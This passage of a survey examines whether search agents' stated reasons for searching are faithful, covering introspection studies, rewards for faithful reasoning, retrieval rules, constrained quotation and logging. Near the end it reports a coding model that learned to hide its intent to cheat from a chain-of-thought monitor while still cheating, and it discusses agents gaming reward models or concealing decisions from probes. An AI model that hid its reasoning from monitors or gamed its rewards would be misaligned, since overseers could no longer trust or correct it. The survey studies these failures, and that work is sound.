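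A search agent that could predict its own actions could use that ability to check its explanations. Before saying "I searched because the passages didn't give the year", it could predict whether it would still have searched if they had given it. But Binder and others had to train the model to make such predictions, and predicting an action doesn't require knowing its cause.

Song and others found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A language model gives every sentence a probability, which is a direct measure of what it has learned about grammar. The researchers asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with these probabilities. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. An agent's claim that it didn't know something is closer to this case than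 to Binder's, because both concern what is in the model's memory.

### Reporting a learned preference

Plunkett and others (2025) gave a model something to report that it couldn't have guessed. They trained it to make choices for invented characters, each with randomly generated preferences that the training never stated. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One character is Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. He values each machine at

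U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each x is a feature such as price or noise, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is the weight he gives it. The model sees only pairs of machines and learns which one he would pick. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it to state the weights. They then calculate the correlation between the stated weights and the weights implied by its choices.

Models of every size learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those implied by their choices. In this comparison, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its weights with any accuracy. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did.

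Accurate reports also came later in training than the choices they described. In another training run of the largest model, after 1,000 steps, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences. The researchers think the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network, where the layers that produce verbal reports could use them. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, and it reported its preferences much better than when they trained every layer.

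Atkinson and colleagues also measured which components of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in how well they reported. The similarity between the two sets of components averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. The accurate reports therefore seem to draw on some of the same computation as the choices, as an explanation should. Researchers could also use this measure to check a model whose claims cannot be verified from its behaviour.

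Reinforcement learning gives a search agent tendencies that nobody wrote down, much like Samsa's taste in washing machines. The most closely studied agents, such as Search-R1, have 3 to 14 billion parameters. In this experiment, ordinary training produced no accurate reports in models of that size. Search-R1 might still describe its habits accurately, but there is little reason to trust its description.

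Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Plunkett's model may have stored knowledge about its preferences without observing itself as it chooses. An agent that knows its tendencies only in this way could truthfully say "I usually search when a question asks for a date" and still be wrong about why it searched this time.

### Memory or document?

Steinmetz Yalon and others (2026) tested a question very close to that of where "2003" came from. They gave models a document that contradicted the models' memory, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model held to each answer, and sorted the results into three groups. Then they showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Success would suggest that the model can tell how far it relies on its memory and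 how far on the document.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make the same predictions from the names alone, such as "France" and "Rome", without the document. The classifiers were right 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Singh and colleagues suspect that both results reflect how common the names are, since models remember facts about famous things better and are less likely to abandon them.

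The comparison favours the classifiers, which learned from up to 450 examples while the models had only 30. But the models needed to beat an observer to demonstrate privileged access, and they didn't. By the same reasoning, an agent that says it already knew when Utzon won the prize may be judging by how famous Utzon is. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people can also mistake familiarity for having memorized something.

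### Noticing an injected thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; first appeared in 2025). The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output, and it must have registered the state internally before or while reporting it.

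To meet these conditions, Lindsey used steering. He told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their minds, steered them towards a concept in some trials, and asked what they noticed. The models sometimes detected the injection, which they could not have inferred from the visible text, and rarely claimed one when there was none. Lindsey concludes that models can give accurate self-reports but do so inconsistently.

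Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were only noticing that something was odd. They couldn't test the Claude models, so they used open ones and added trials without steering, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance at distinguishing steering from prompt manipulation, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly argue that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept.

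Whether models can detect their own internal states is still disputed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines only the first token of the model's reply, so the model can't be inferring anything from its own words. It concludes that the model processes information about its internal state before it answers. This design alone doesn't rule out that the model has only a general sense that something is odd.

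Singh and colleagues also ask for more than most users of a search agent need. They think real introspection requires the model to represent its own states as states, so a simple mechanism that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too high wouldn't count. But such a mechanism would be enough for a user who wants to know why the agent searched. If doubt about the year reliably caused the agent to say "I wasn't sure of the year", and it said so only then, the statement would be a faithful explanation whether or not we called the process behind it introspection.

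A model that notices a strong artificial disturbance also may not be able to explain an ordinary decision. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models into tool calls, the models mostly invented support for the call instead of noticing anything wrong.

### Asking an agent what it knew before it searched

None of these experiments tested a search agent on its own searches. The nearest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that small models judge poorly whether they need a tool, but those models made that judgment before they acted.

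Researchers could test any agent directly, including commercial ones. They would let it answer a few hundred questions with search on and ask after each one, "Could you have answered this without searching?" Closed-book runs would show which of its replies were true. A different model would read the same trajectories and answer the same question about the agent. To make the comparison fair, this observer should first see some of the agent's other runs and their closed-book results, like the observer in Binder's experiment.

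The agent might do badly only because it has now read the answer, "2003", and overestimates what it knew before searching. Researchers should therefore also ask a fresh copy that has seen only the question. They should repeat the test with the agent's thoughts deleted, to see how many of its correct replies came from rereading "I need to find the year". If the agent did no better than the observer in any of these versions, users would learn as much about its searches by showing the log to another model as by asking the agent.

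## Can training make the explanations more faithful?

Outcome-only training rewards a false thought as much as a true one if the right answer follows. Before reinforcement learning, developers can choose which written reasons the model imitates, and during it they can add a reward for the explanation itself.

### Reasons written after the fact

Many tool-using models first learn by imitating example runs, including the reasons written in them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, had o3 answer hard research questions with search tools, which took about 20 tool calls per question on average, and kept the runs that reached the correct answer. OpenAI doesn't release o3's reasoning, so the runs contained queries and results but no thoughts. Zhang and colleagues therefore had o3 write short thoughts to fill the gaps, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the completed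 runs.

InfoAgent was first trained on reasons for searching that o3 wrote after it had already searched. Suppose o3 suspected that Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House and searched only to check. When it later had to explain the query "Sydney Opera House architect", it would probably write "I need to find the architect", which is what any reader would infer from the query. InfoAgent would then learn to write the same thing.

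But a reason that was false of o3 can still be true of InfoAgent. InfoAgent writes its thought before its query, so the thought can cause the query even though the training examples were produced in the opposite order. The same holds for the handwritten examples in ReAct. Imitation raised InfoAgent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 1.0% to 4.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.3%. The reinforcement learning may also have changed how its thoughts affect its queries.

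It's unclear how many other agents learned from reasons like these. InfoAgent is probably not the only one, because any developer who trains an agent on runs from a commercial model with hidden reasoning also has to fill in the missing reasoning.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, found that the reasons in training examples affect what a model learns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zoom in on images and run code. From 2,000 example runs, they kept the 320 tool-using runs with the most reasoning before each call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training text about the same. After identical reinforcement learning, the model trained on the smaller set got 69.75% of test questions right, compared with 66.24% for the full set. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths reached 68.39%, so the reasoning before each call may account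 for only 1.4 points of the gain. In another experiment, cutting out the middle of each reason while leaving the tool calls unchanged lowered accuracy from 67.92% to 65.85%.

These results show that fuller reasons make better training material, whether or not they are true. They don't show that the model learned when it needs a tool. With the filtered examples, a judge model rated the first tool call as justified more often on one test (43.8% against 18.2%) but less often on another (46.9% against 62.5%).

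### Rewarding thoughts that fit the evidence

Zhou and colleagues turned their measures of fit into training rewards, in a method called VERITAS. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 again with the reward

R = EM + 0.05 × Information-Think + 0.02 × Think-Answer

and also tried each of the two added terms alone. Larger weights made the agent's answers worse.

VERITAS gives Think-Search a weight of zero because existing agents already scored well on it and leaving it out simplified training. The training therefore never directly rewards the link between a stated reason and the search that follows, which is what a user asks about with "why did you search?"

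Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reward model, because running a large commercial judge on every thought would have made training too slow and expensive. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's runs, and trained the Qwen model on most of them to give the same labels. The reward model agreed with Claude on about 90% of the held-out examples, and with a researcher's labels on 91 of 100.

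They also rewarded only the final answer during the first pass through the training data, then gradually raised the weights of the new rewards over the next half pass. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Training reward | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Search | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.764 | 0.150 |
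| Answer and Information-Think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| Answer, Information-Think and Think-Answer | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

The second row comes from a released version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for correct formatting. It answers slightly more accurately than the ordinary version, but its thoughts fit the evidence much less well. They were in the right place, as the reward required, but had little in them. Zhou and colleagues read its runs and found that it often went straight from a set of results to "I need to find out" and another query, without discussing what it had found. It tended to continue until it ran out of searches and had to answer, so its last thought didn't contain the answer, which explains the very low Think-Answer score.

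Both the fit and the accuracy improved with the Information-Think reward. The accuracy gain is small but probably real, since it appeared on all seven question sets, and three repeated training runs gave averages between 0.442 and 0.446.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful thinking helps the agent find the right answer, but their results for individual question sets don't fit this conclusion well. On Natural Questions, Information-Think rose the most, from 0.762 to 0.933, but accuracy rose the least, from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Information-Think barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354, but accuracy rose the most, from 0.381 to 0.423. The reward may have raised accuracy in some other way, for instance by changing how the agent searches. Think-Search also fell on Natural Questions, from 0.950 to 0.855.

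Another weakness of the Information-Think scores is that they came from the same reward model used in training. An agent that learned to exploit this model's mistakes would score higher without writing better thoughts. The rise in Think-Answer is safer evidence because, in the third row of the table, the agent earned no reward for it and a simple string match scored it.

The delay matters for the same reason. When Zhou and colleagues introduced the Information-Think reward from the start, the score rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. They think the agent learned to exploit the reward before exploring different ways of searching. This is plausible, but accuracy was still no worse than Search-R1's. If the score measured faithfulness reliably, someone who cared mainly about explanations would prefer the agent with 0.766. Zhou and colleagues suspect exploitation mainly because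 the agent's answers were less accurate, and nothing in the score itself indicated a problem.

### Can a judge reward more than coherent text?

Suppose VERITAS trains the opera house agent to write "Passages 2 and 4 give the year as 2003" before it answers. A judge can confirm that the passages give that year, but the agent can earn the full reward by summarizing its search results and then answering from memory.

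Training could still make the summary a cause of the answer. Researchers could test this by changing 2003 to 1998 in the summaries of both the VERITAS agent and the original Search-R1. If the VERITAS agent followed the altered summaries more often, its training would have given its thoughts more influence over its answers, as well as making them more coherent.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check. A verifier compared each step of the model's reasoning with the evidence that people had already marked as necessary for answering each multi-hop question. In the best version, when a run did better than other attempts at the same question, training rewarded only the supported steps. When a run did worse, training penalized only the unsupported steps. The model could therefore no longer get credit for an irrelevant step by guessing the right answer.

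FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. If the model was right on a share x₀ of questions before training and wrong on a share y₀, the reward is y₀ for a correct answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and zero for declining a question it could have answered. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 59.2% of the MuSiQue questions and wrong on 16.3%. With those rates, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than about 78% likely to be right. This encourages the model to decline to answer when its documents aren't enough, which is also when a retrieval agent should search again.

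During FaithRL training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while outcome-only training hardly changed it. FaithRL also produced about half as many wrong answers as outcome-only training (7.3% versus 14.4%), with almost the same rate of correct ones.

Gui and colleagues supplied the documents, so the model didn't search in these experiments. They also call a step "faithful" if the evidence supports it, which only tests something like citation correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-written reference answers applies here, since the marked evidence shows how the model should have reasoned.

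### Rewarding a citation for its effect

A reward can depend on an experiment instead of a judge. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measured what happens to a statement's probability when the model sees only the text it cited, and when it sees everything else:

reward = log p(statement | only the cited text) − log p(statement | all the text except what it cited)

The reward is high if the model is likely to produce the statement from the cited text alone and unlikely to produce it from the rest of the text. The model computes both probabilities itself, so nobody has to label citations.

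The table applies this to the invented probabilities for the opera house run, assuming that passages 1, 3 and 5 make no difference.

| Citation | Probability with only the cited passages | Probability without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| [2][4] | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| [3] | 0.30 | 0.98 | −1.18 |
| All five passages | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

The agent's actual citation, "[2]", earns no reward, because passage 4 can take the place of passage 2 when it is missing. Citing both earns the highest reward. This handles overdetermination sensibly, but citing every passage earns just as much.

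A model can exploit this reward by citing too much. Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already able to cite, write ten candidate citations for each statement. They then trained it to prefer the highest-reward candidate over its original citation. The winning candidates tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned to write longer citations, and the average length rose from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. On HotpotQA, citation precision, a measure of how much of the cited text is relevant, fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. To prevent this, they padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%.

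On a benchmark of long documents, training raised the combined score for precision and completeness from 73.8 to 77.9, or to 79.1 when the trained model also picked the best of ten candidates. GPT-4o scored the answers by checking whether the cited text supported the statements. Rewarding influence thus improved support, as expected if the text that leads a model to a statement usually supports it. Repeating Khan and Bhuyan's test with planted words could show whether the citations also became more faithful. In that test, agents trained only on outcomes did little or no better than their base model.

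SelfCite can't train a model to report that an answer came from memory, because when the model can answer from memory, citing any passage and citing nothing both get a reward of about zero. Like ContextCite, the method also misses any influence a passage had on the answer through the model's earlier sentences. Chuang and colleagues supplied the documents, so they didn't test whether a passage had led to a later search.

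### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The approach SelfCite uses to train citations can also work for explanations in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B". They then removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed and to what, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result.

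On new questions, the trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hints had made a difference in about half. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same Qwen results, reached 58.1%. The models ranked in the same order when predicting the effects of activation patching inside Qwen, where the trained copy scored 64.0%, Llama 54.1% and the untrained model 5.0%.

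Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. For the hints, the copy could have an advantage simply because it can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama would often choose a different answer. This wouldn't require the copy to observe its own internal state, but it would still give a user an accurate account of whether the hint mattered.

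These explanations describe how the model behaved before training, but the training could change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of how an earlier version, or a similar model from another family, behaved. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe. This happened when the training explanations remained close enough to what the model currently did. When other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed to match, without new examples.

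Developers could apply this to a retrieval agent by asking it after each run, "Would you have answered 2003 without searching?" and "Would you have given the same answer without passage 2?" They could find the correct replies by running the agent without search and with altered passages. A wrong reply would lose reward, even if it was plausible and fitted the log. Li and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples, and each example about a decision to search would require many runs of the agent. The agent might also learn a shortcut, such as saying "yes" about anything famous, so developers would have to test it on famous facts that it doesn't know.

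Li and colleagues also suggest training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. Developers could reward an agent for writing "I need to find out" only when it can't answer in closed-book runs, and for searching only after it has written this. Its stated reasons would become more accurate, but it would also stop checking answers it already had, and users may want those checks. A better version would let the agent write "I think it was 2003, but I'll check", and reward that sentence when it is true.

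An untested proposal is to penalize a model for deciding early whether to search. During training, a probe would try to predict the decision from the model's activations before the model writes anything. The model would lose reward when the probe succeeded, in the hope that it would learn to decide while reasoning. But probes often succeed by detecting something about the question, such as a strange name, so the penalty could fall on a model that hasn't decided yet. It would also discourage quick decisions on easy questions. Worst of all, the model could learn to represent its decision in a way that the probe can't read, which would make it harder to study.

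### Should anyone reward the reasoning?

The same danger applies to written reasoning. Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI (2025) trained a coding model with a penalty whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the general argument against training the reasoning directly. A model's written reasoning can contain information that its training discourages it from showing in its outputs, and developers may lose that information if they reward the reasoning itself.

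OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training. This is hard to do consistently. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report disclosing that graders had seen the reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") of some recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

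OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that reinforcement learning at the scale used for the company's frontier models doesn't seem to make their reasoning much harder to monitor. The paper defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Reasoning could help a monitor make such predictions and still give the wrong reason for a particular search.

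VERITAS and FaithRL are the best evidence against these worries, because both rewarded reasoning and made the answers better, or at least no worse. But they don't rule out the danger. Baker's model could get more reward by hiding its intention, whereas a search agent usually gets no extra reward for misdescribing a passage. The incentive to mislead would be stronger if a judge marked down honest thoughts that look bad, such as "I already know this, but I'll search anyway". The agent could then learn to write "I need to find out" and search exactly as before, a possibility neither study tested.

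OpenAI's practice would rule out the VERITAS reward, which requires a grader to read the thoughts. It would still allow citation rewards based on removing text, and rewards for replies to later questions that closed-book runs can check. This seems the safer way to train an agent that people mainly want to question after the fact. It wouldn't necessarily make the thoughts before each search truer, and it could still change them, because the same weights produce the thoughts and the replies. Developers would therefore have to test the thoughts again after training, for instance by resampling them.

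## What can be built or recorded so that less rests on the agent's word?

Even after training, a user has to take each of the agent's explanations on trust. Developers can reduce the need for that trust by fixing in advance when the system searches or what text its answer may draw on. They can also keep records that let someone else test an explanation later.

### Letting a rule decide when to search

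In one variant of ReAct, the program searched whenever the model's answers from memory disagreed. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar rule to every sentence of a long answer. Its system, FLARE, searches once with the user's question and then repeats three steps.

1. The model drafts its next sentence without seeing any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the program keeps the sentence.
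3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a query, searches, and has the model write the sentence again using the results.

We also know how the program makes each query from the model's draft. In one version, it removes every token with a probability below a second threshold and searches for what remains. If the model drafts "Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2001" but is unsure of the year, the query becomes "Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in", which makes the search less likely to favour pages that agree with a wrong guess. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing uncertain tokens raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%.

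After the first search, the program searches only when some token in the draft has a probability below θ, so anyone with the stored probabilities can confirm why it searched. But a low probability doesn't mean the model lacked the fact. The model might give "won" a low probability only because "received" would fit equally well, and the program would then search even if the model gave the year a probability close to 1.

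*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error in a run by DRAGIN, a successor to FLARE that combines several internal signals. The model was confident about an incorrect name for a film director and uncertain about "II", which it was copying from the question.

### What the rule costs

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on a GPT-3.5 model. With FLARE, the model answered 51.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 39.4% with a single fixed search and 42.4% when the model itself decided when to search and wrote the queries. FLARE's rule therefore did better than the model's own choices, though this model had learned to search only from examples in its prompt. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other tasks, short replies in a conversation and long answers to open-ended questions.

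The advantage over a single search didn't hold for later models. Min and colleagues tested OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. FLARE and DRAGIN did worse than a single fixed search in all six combinations of model and dataset. Min and colleagues attribute this to the models often being confident when they are wrong.

One rule for deciding when to search uses counts of names in OLMo-2's public training text instead of the model's confidence. The program searches before answering if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average. It then extracts the claims in each drafted sentence as pairs of names, and searches again if a pair never appears close together in the text's roughly 4 trillion tokens. This beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 percentage points.

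If the program searches because two names never appear together in the training text, an outsider can check that reason without access to the model. But the reason can still mislead. The program may search because the training text uses "NYC" and the draft uses "New York City". If the model wrongly drafts "Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2001", the program will probably find Utzon and 2001 together somewhere in the text and not search. A small language model extracts the names, so its errors can also start or prevent a search.

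For models whose training text is secret, Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's training text as a substitute. GPT-5-chat reached 59.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with their rule for when to search and 48.3% with its own web search tool. But the tool searched the open web, while searches under the rule used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the rule.

*Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses a simpler rule. The model writes a short draft without documents, and its average uncertainty over those tokens determines whether to search. This gives one clear reason per question, but the program can't respond to a gap that appears halfway through the answer. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) finds that rules based on confidence can also trigger a search too late, after the model has written something false.

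The developer chooses the threshold. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), raising it reduced the number of searches with little loss of accuracy. Part of the reason for any search is therefore where the developer set the threshold, and the developer may have set it there to save money.

A rule for when to search also prevents searches that its designer didn't foresee. If the rule allows a search only when the model is uncertain, a confident model won't search even when the user wants a source or the fact may have changed since training. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that standard measures of uncertainty may not rise when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the answer, which is when another search would be most useful.

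### Answering from selected quotations

Developers can also restrict what the model sees when it answers. The idea comes from text classifiers in which one component selects words from a document and another classifies the document from those words alone. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) builds on this design. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the guarantee that the selected words were responsible for the classification, because the classifier used nothing else.

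In the opera house run, one model would read the five passages and select a sentence from passage 2 that gives the year. A second model would receive only the question and that sentence, so passage 4 could not directly shape the answer. The developer would also have to withhold the agent's earlier thoughts from the second model, because a thought that sums up passage 4 would reveal its content.

The guarantee is weaker when the second model is a language model rather than a simple classifier, because a language model may have learned in training that Utzon won in 2003. Running it without any documents would test for this.

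*This Reads Like That* (2023) summarizes a different objection, which Jacovi and Goldberg raised in 2021. The selecting component can decide the answer itself and then choose words that make the other component give the same answer. A model that has memorized 2003 as the answer could skip a passage that gives another year and quote one that gives 2003. The answer would still depend on the quotation, but the model would have chosen the quotation to match its memorized answer.

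Jacovi and Goldberg proposed reversing the order, so that the model answers from the full text and then selects a portion that is enough by itself to produce the same answer. This shows that the selected text is sufficient, but no longer guarantees that nothing else in the full text affected the answer.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, applied the idea to long answers and summaries. Google's Gemini model first selects short spans from the documents, then groups them into a plan and writes one sentence from each group. But its input at the writing step includes much of the text around the marked spans, so there is no guarantee that each sentence draws only on the selected spans.

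The version tested with human raters is looser still. It plans and writes in a single step, and each citation lists the spans that the model planned to use for that sentence. The model names these spans before writing, but its plan is the only evidence that it used them.

For long answers, the raters found that the cited spans fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% when Gemini cited whole documents in the usual way. For summaries, the cited spans did worse, fully supporting 79.9% of sentences compared with 89.3% for whole documents. Of the 109 unsupported sentences that Slobodkin and colleagues examined, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the selected text, so the model had evidently used text it hadn't selected.

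Showing the model only the selected spans would stop this but would probably reduce quality. When Slobodkin and colleagues hid the earlier sentences of the answer from the model, about 30% of the sentences they checked fitted together less well. Their method is also slower than ordinary writing because it needs several calls to the model.

A larger drawback is that the selecting step can leave out something the answer needs. *Faithful in Steps* (2026), which tested models on images and text, found that filtering the retrieved material improved citations. Filtering also improved answers to questions that need one piece of evidence, but made answers to multi-hop questions worse.

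Stronger models also don't always select all the evidence they need. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to return each answer with the line numbers it was based on. When an answer depended on two lines, models sometimes cited only one of them. A second model that saw only the cited lines would have to guess the rest or recall it from training.

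### Making sure that a quotation is real

In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe a program that guarantees only that text in brackets is copied exactly from the retrieved documents. After the model generates an opening bracket, the program sets the probability of every next token to zero unless it continues an exact passage from those documents or closes the bracket. The program does not restrict text outside the brackets.

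In tests on three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, 98% to 100% of the quotations appeared word for word in the documents when the constraint was on. Without it, the share fell as low as 37% for one model on medical questions. The few failures with the constraint seem to happen when the model joins the bracket to the next letter in one token, so the program doesn't notice the bracket.

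Averaged over four question sets, accuracy (the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference) rose for two models and fell by 0.2 points for the third. But answers took about twice as long on average, and five to six times as long when the model had five passages to quote from, which is the more realistic case for a search agent.

This design proves that the quoted words appear in the passages, but it doesn't show why the model chose them. If the model learned the answer 2003 in training, it can open a bracket and write "2003" as long as that number appears anywhere in the five passages, even as the date of something else. Longer quotations would make such accidental matches rarer.

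### What a log can settle

An agent without any of these constraints still leaves a log. A good log records each query and its time, the pages returned, the pages opened, and the text that reached the model. The last three can differ. A search may return ten links with a line of text for each, the agent may open two, and the software may cut the end off a long page before it reaches the model. If the agent cites the missing part, the log shows that the model couldn't have got it from that page.

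A log can help locate a failure, although it can't confirm why the agent searched or which passages it relied on. Chaduvula and colleagues had a judge model read logs from airline-booking and web tasks and mark several kinds of error, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Agents had lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. A developer can use this to decide where to look, though a hard task could cause both the error and the failure.

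A log is also better than the agent's own description of how its search works. Omena, Tucci and Kishwar, in *Before AI agents act for us*, asked GPT-4o with web search the same questions from December 2024 to July 2025. When asked which search provider it used, it sometimes named none, sometimes several, and sometimes only Microsoft's Bing. It attributed the ranking of results at different times to Google's PageRank, to Bing and to itself, often citing Reddit posts. OpenAI may have changed its arrangements during those eight months, but the answers never mentioned a change. A single log field recording the search provider would have shown which one it used.

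Omena and colleagues also found that the model's sources changed when they challenged its credibility. A Harvard library guide appeared only after they asked the model why its sources were credible. A user who asks this may therefore receive a better list of sources than the one used for the original answer.

### What to store for a replay

Experimenters can replay a run with one thing changed only if someone stored what the run depended on.

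| What to store | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | A newer model with the same name may search differently |
| The whole prompt, including tool descriptions and the format template | Small changes to these can start or stop a tool call |
| Every thought, query and action in order | The replay has to start from the middle of the run |
| The retrieved text as the model received it | Web pages change, and the software may have shortened them |
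| Sampling settings and any random seed | They affect how much runs vary by chance |
| The search engine and its documents, or a fixed copy | The altered run may send a query that the original didn't |

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that includes a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and hashes of its evidence. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text is altered. Someone can use it to prove that a stored page is the original but can't recover the page from it, so a replay needs the text as well. The plan summary does the least to reduce reliance on the agent's word, because it is another account that someone would have to check. Raza and colleagues haven't tested the record in a working system.

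Only the provider of a commercial agent can keep most of these things. Even with a perfect log, an outside auditor can't replay the run once the provider has withdrawn the model.

### What users see

Users of a product see much less than the log. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the original. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 4 also described summaries, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. By contrast, DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning in its own product in 2025, and someone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning.

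A summary adds another place where an explanation can go wrong. Suppose the agent's thought is "I think it was 2003, but I'll check", and the summary reads "Looking up the year of Utzon's prize". The summary is accurate, but it omits that the agent had an answer before it searched. Showing the full reasoning might not be enough either. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

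A list of sources is also selective. As Amani and colleagues found, it can leave out retrieved pages that support claims in the answer.

### Do people check?

People seem to trust citations without reading them. Ding and others (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

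In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and others (2025) found that adding an explanation made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Providing sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Sources can therefore protect readers, at least in an experiment where the sources are relevant and people have a reason to look at them.

Outside experiments, few people open the sources cited in an AI answer. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many of those searches were probably casual, and people may check more often when a mistake would be serious.

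Shorter citations make checking faster. Slobodkin and colleagues' raters took 35 seconds to check a long answer against selected spans and 59 seconds against whole documents. These raters were paid to check, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary users would check at all. A product could print the quotation next to the claim so that users don't have to click. With Signé and colleagues' constraint, they could be nearly certain that the quotation was real.
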